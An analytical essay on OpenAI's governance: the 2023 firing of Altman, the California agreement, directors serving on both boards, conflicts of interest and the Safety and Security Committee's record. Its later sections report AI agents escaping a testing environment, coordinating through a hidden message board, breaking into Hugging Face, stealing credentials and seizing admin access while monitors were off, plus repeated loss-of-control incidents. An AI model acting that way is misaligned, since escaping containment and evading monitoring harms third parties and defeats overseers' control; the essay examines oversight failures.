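Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have never publicly opposed their company's managers, OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within five days. OpenAI has since replaced most of the board, tightened its conflict policy and accepted conditions from two state attorneys general. The directors now have formal powers over safety, but OpenAI publishes little about how they use them, so much of their record is uncertain.

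### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company, and even Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Three of the four, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders with no equity in OpenAI, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist.

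The outside directors could fire Altman without losing money, and nobody had the legal power to overrule them. But people with money at stake could make the decision impossible to carry out. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they risked losing the proceeds if the company fell apart. Almost all of them threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind about the firing. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats in the deal that brought Altman back. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

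Money was probably not the only reason for the revolt, since many employees admired Altman and the board had barely explained itself. But the episode shows that having directors who own no shares can do little to help. The directors still need staff and computing power to pursue the mission, and in 2023 people with a financial interest in OpenAI supplied both.

Sutskever described the decision to dismiss Altman under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. He thought the directors had rushed because they lacked experience, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly about it. The directors were independent of Altman,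 but they had no reliable way to find out what was happening inside the company or how its staff would react.

### The WilmerHale review and Musk's lawsuit

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

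Bret Taylor and Larry Summers oversaw the review of Altman's dismissal. Neither had taken part in the dismissal, so they were disinterested in the usual sense, but both had joined the board under the deal that reinstated him. A finding that he should be removed would have undone that deal and perhaps set off another revolt. The published summary of the review may still be accurate, but without the full findings, outsiders can't check whether the evidence supported it.

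If WilmerHale was right about the cause, the dismissal is weaker evidence about the conflict between profit and safety than people often assume. It shows that the directors could legally remove a chief executive they no longer trusted, but couldn't make the removal last when investors and employees wanted to keep him.

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board when the review of his 2023 firing ended, and three new outside directors joined at the same time. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, a whistleblower hotline and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy that it has never published in detail.

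The trial in Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about Altman's investments and about how OpenAI's directors had used their power over new models. Musk argued that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity he helped to fund into a business for private gain. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission.

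### What OpenAI agreed with California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate in the state. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation that included extensive negotiations with OpenAI. The resulting agreement, his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is dated October 27, a day before the restructuring went through. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms.

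The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. The table shows its ratings for the terms most relevant to conflicts of interest. "Presumed compliant" means the campaign saw no sign of a breach but could not confirm that OpenAI was keeping its promise.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Directors of the PBC consider only the mission | Potentially noncompliant |
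| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | It belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions | Presumed compliant |
| Power over releases | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds allow it | Compliant |
| Chair of the SSC | He or she sits only on the nonprofit board but can attend all PBC board and committee meetings | Presumed compliant |
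| Second nonprofit-only director | One must be in place within a year | Not yet due |
| PBC board | A majority of directors are independent, as judged by the PBC board itself | Potentially noncompliant |
| Audit, pay and nominations committees | Every member is independent | Uncertain |
| Directors on both boards | They take annual training on their duties to each | Presumed compliant |
| Progress towards the mission | The PBC reports to the public at least once a year | Not yet due |

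The first term matters most for the conflict that nearly all the directors share. Directors of a PBC normally have to balance stockholders' interests against the public's, but on safety and security, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". That includes the foundation's interest, since it is one of the largest stockholders. In the earlier example, where delaying a model would lose the company $20 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to disregard that loss.

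However, nobody can observe what a director had in mind. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and a director who wants a quick release can sincerely argue that humanity will benefit sooner. The rule only stops directors from making an argument they might otherwise have made in the meeting.

OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". Halting a dangerous model clearly would, but shifting computing power from safety researchers to product teams could count as a safety matter or as ordinary budgeting. Not For Private Gain also criticized the rule in 2025 for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company might profit by opposing a law that would protect the public.

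The promise of an independent majority has a more familiar weakness, because the PBC board decides who meets the agreement's largely standard definition of independence. The three committees rely on the same judgment, so if the board wrongly treats a major customer's chief executive as independent, that person can also join the committee that reviews conflicted deals or sets Altman's pay. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not said who sat on these committees.

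The training is probably the least effective safeguard. It should help directors remember which organisation they are serving when they vote, but it won't make them less loyal to the other. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

The agreement has an outside enforcer, unlike an ordinary company policy. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office can ask for meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and with senior managers of the public benefit corporation (PBC) every quarter, and it can take disputes to a San Francisco court. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could intervene if, for commercial reasons, the Safety and Security Committee failed to halt a dangerous release. They would then be acting for members of the public, who can't sue a PBC's directors themselves.

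### Nine directors on both boards

The nonprofit controls the PBC because it can appoint and remove the PBC's directors. This would be a strong check if different people sat on the two boards. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics a year after the agreement, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC board. If the other two thought the PBC was neglecting safety and wanted to replace some of its directors, they would need at least four of those nine to vote to remove their colleagues, or possibly themselves, from the PBC board.

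The nonprofit's main power depends on its directors being willing to overrule the PBC, but nine of them would be overruling a board they also sit on. There is still a case for some overlap, because directors who sit on both boards learn more about the business than a separate charity board would, and the 2023 board suffered from knowing too little. Two separate boards could also spend their time fighting each other.

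The PBC's stockholders can also remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that stockholders could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. That would be difficult while the foundation keeps a large stake. If the foundation opposed a removal with 26% of the votes, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to favour it. Even so, a director who expects to need investors' goodwill has some reason not to annoy them.

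OpenAI filled its second nonprofit-only seat on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. It chose Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop one of the main methods of training language models while there. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The *OpenAI Report Card* counts this as meeting the minimum requirement. But the agreement says that at least "one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the SSC's chair will serve only on the nonprofit board. Read strictly, that could mean that someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to leave the PBC board. OpenAI instead added a new director, and the number of people serving on both boards did not fall. Following the strict reading would have separated the boards a little more, though it might not have brought in anyone with Christiano's knowledge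 of AI safety.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these numbers were rough. By November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano also said that AI labs should stop their work on algorithms "right now".

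Few companies would appoint a director with Christiano's views, so his appointment is evidence that OpenAI will tolerate disagreement. His public statements may also matter more than his vote. In the research on Chinese boards, dissent worked mainly by alerting outsiders, and Christiano can do that even if the committee's votes stay private. There is no public sign yet that he has changed what OpenAI does, but he had been on the board for only about two months when he made the November remarks.

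### Customers and partners on the board

Altman is the only OpenAI director who works for the company, so by the narrowest definition of independence, OpenAI has far more independent directors than it promised. Not For Private Gain still rates the company "potentially noncompliant" because a majority of its directors run companies that are important OpenAI customers, hold interests in the AI industry or have other business ties to OpenAI.

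Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026. OpenAI's website profiles both banks as customers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, defended the choice, saying that Vélez and Vince had "used technology to reshape financial services and expand opportunity at global scale". He added that their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

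Taylor's answer explains why they are useful but doesn't address their conflict. A stock exchange might not object either. Vince could pass the NYSE's 2% test even if BNY paid OpenAI $300 million a year, because BNY's annual revenue is well over $15 billion.

How serious this tie is depends on the decision. If OpenAI were setting prices for banks, Vélez and Vince would have an obvious conflict, and recusal would deal with it. The conflict is less clear when the board is deciding whether to delay a model, because their banks might want the model soon but also have a lot to lose from AI-assisted hacking. In safety decisions, being a customer is probably a weaker conflict than owning shares in OpenAI.

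Some directors have closer ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. Taylor is also chief executive of Sierra, a software company that is one of OpenAI's official partners. D'Angelo, the only outside director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat, owns part of the chip maker Cerebras, as do Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California, double the figure that came up at Musk's trial.

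D'Angelo's stake could affect his decisions on safety as well as purchasing. OpenAI named him to its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and a long pause in training would reduce the need for computing power. The conflict could be trivial, since the stake may matter as little to him as Altman's does to Altman. But OpenAI has not published the standard its board uses to decide whether a conflict is trivial.

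### The safety committee's powers and record

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 with Altman as a member, so he was helping to supervise himself. Four months later the company made it an independent committee without him. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. If all four still serve alongside Christiano, three of the five also sit on the PBC board.

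Managers make the first decision about a model's safety. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) then oversees those decisions. Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the SSC can also halt a release that the company's own rules would allow.

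The committee has used this power at least twice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee asked for more data on many other occasions, which also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI's directors can restrain its managers. It also fits a study of Israeli board minutes, which found that directors asked for more information much more often than they openly disagreed. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance is unsurprising if each delay lasted a few days and cost little, but his testimony would be much stronger evidence if the committee held back a major product for two months while a rival gained customers.

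The SSC's members have other jobs, and they need help to check what managers tell them. The agreement entitles the nonprofit to PBC staff and resources free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had used this right to give the SSC dedicated staff. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive.

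When a lawyer at Musk's trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". It would be wasteful for the foundation to build a second safety laboratory, but checking a safety test takes much less work than running one. Even three or four researchers who worked only for the SSC could choose which results to examine and tell the directors if a summary left out something important.

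Without such staff, the committee depends on safety employees at the PBC, and many senior ones have left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the heads of safety systems and ethics and a former head of mission alignment among the recent departures. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

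### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

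OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem, according to the timeline that Not For Private Gain assembled from the company's disclosures and news reports:

- From May 12, agents communicated on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI saw this that month but did not understand its significance.
- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
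- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI had not realised until then that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning did not run on these tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned top executives about inadequate monitoring months earlier. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If that is accurate, they put the release schedule ahead of a safety concern, the kind of choice the mission-only rule should prevent.

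OpenAI has not said whether the SSC knew about any of this before July 16. The committee may have heard nothing, because the employees wrote to executives and the responders thought the activity was harmless. In that case, OpenAI had the same fault as Boeing, where managers decided what the directors heard about safety. If the committee did know about the earlier escapes and let the tests continue, its own judgment was at fault. Better reporting would fix the first problem but not the second.

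The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped because these models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The agreement also says that the committee oversees safety in "model development and deployment" and can approve or refuse the public benefit corporation's actions on safety. Those words seem broad enough to cover a dangerous test, but the contract that sets out the approval right is not public, so it isn't clear whether managers had to ask the committee before running one.

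More is known about the committee's role afterwards. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". SecurityBrief US reported that the company was also regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and their effects. These steps are sensible, but this is the company's account of its own supervision. According to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report on InternetUA, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions about his views.

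A dispute over dismissals has made the investigation harder to judge. In October, three former employees published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI, and the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the dismissed employees included people involved in investigating the break-in. Whoever is right about the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to take bad news to the directors.

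California Attorney General Bonta's office sued both the foundation and the PBC in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was foreseeable and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

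The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which would also apply to a company without a nonprofit board. But Bonta also named the foundation as a defendant, seeking to hold the nonprofit responsible along with the business it controls. This gives directors who thought of the foundation as a grantmaker a reason to reconsider.

### Who decided to pause training?

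OpenAI held back its work three times in the following months. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

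The public evidence suggests that managers made all three decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the August pause, attributes the decision to "we" throughout and mentions neither the board nor the SSC. That matches the Preparedness Framework, which leaves such decisions to the company's leadership. Reports of the second pause also attribute it to the company. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

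The directors may still have influenced these decisions. The SSC was receiving regular briefings in August, and managers who expected it to block GPT-6.1 Astra would have had good reason to withdraw the model first. But the two delays Kolter testified about came before any of these events. Unless OpenAI says otherwise, the later pauses don't count as part of the SSC's record.

OpenAI said that the new security requirements associated with its August pause had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. In comments reported by Axios, Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to or are forced to.

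OpenAI had also promised to stop developing any model that posed a "Critical" hacking risk until it had better safeguards, and it had preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, posed one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company deserves credit for keeping an expensive promise. But commercial interests also favoured caution that summer. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, regulators were asking questions and the company hoped to sell shares to the public. Another escape could have cost its owners far more than two weeks of training. These pauses therefore don't show what managers or directors would do if caution were against the company's commercial interests and there were no outside scrutiny.

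The release of Astra may be a better test of the SSC. OpenAI said on August 18 that it still had to revise its framework for models like Astra, then released it within about three weeks. According to TechCrunch, the committee has the final say on such releases, so it must have approved this one or chosen not to stop it. The new safeguards may well have justified that choice, but the committee has not explained its decision, and OpenAI had not previously published a standard that models rated Critical would have to meet.

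Directors may also be the main people who can hold managers to OpenAI's promise to stop development when a model reaches a critical level. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower set of rules to comply with AI laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain points out that California can penalise the company for breaking these rules, but that they leave out the promise to stop. If managers decided that a pause was too expensive, California's law would not make them keep the promise, but the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could if it learned of the decision in time.

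### The first annual report

The PBC also agreed to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Counting from the restructuring, the first report was due by late October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one by early December. The agreement doesn't set an exact date, so the company could argue that a report on its first full year should come after that year ended.

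Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to cover when the SSC delayed models, what managers told it about the escapes, how directors handle their duties to two boards and which directors count as independent. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets. For example, it could say that the SSC delayed a model for six weeks over a hacking risk without describing the weakness it found. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders have little to verify about the committee he sits on beyond Kolter's testimony about two delays, which is available only because Musk sued.
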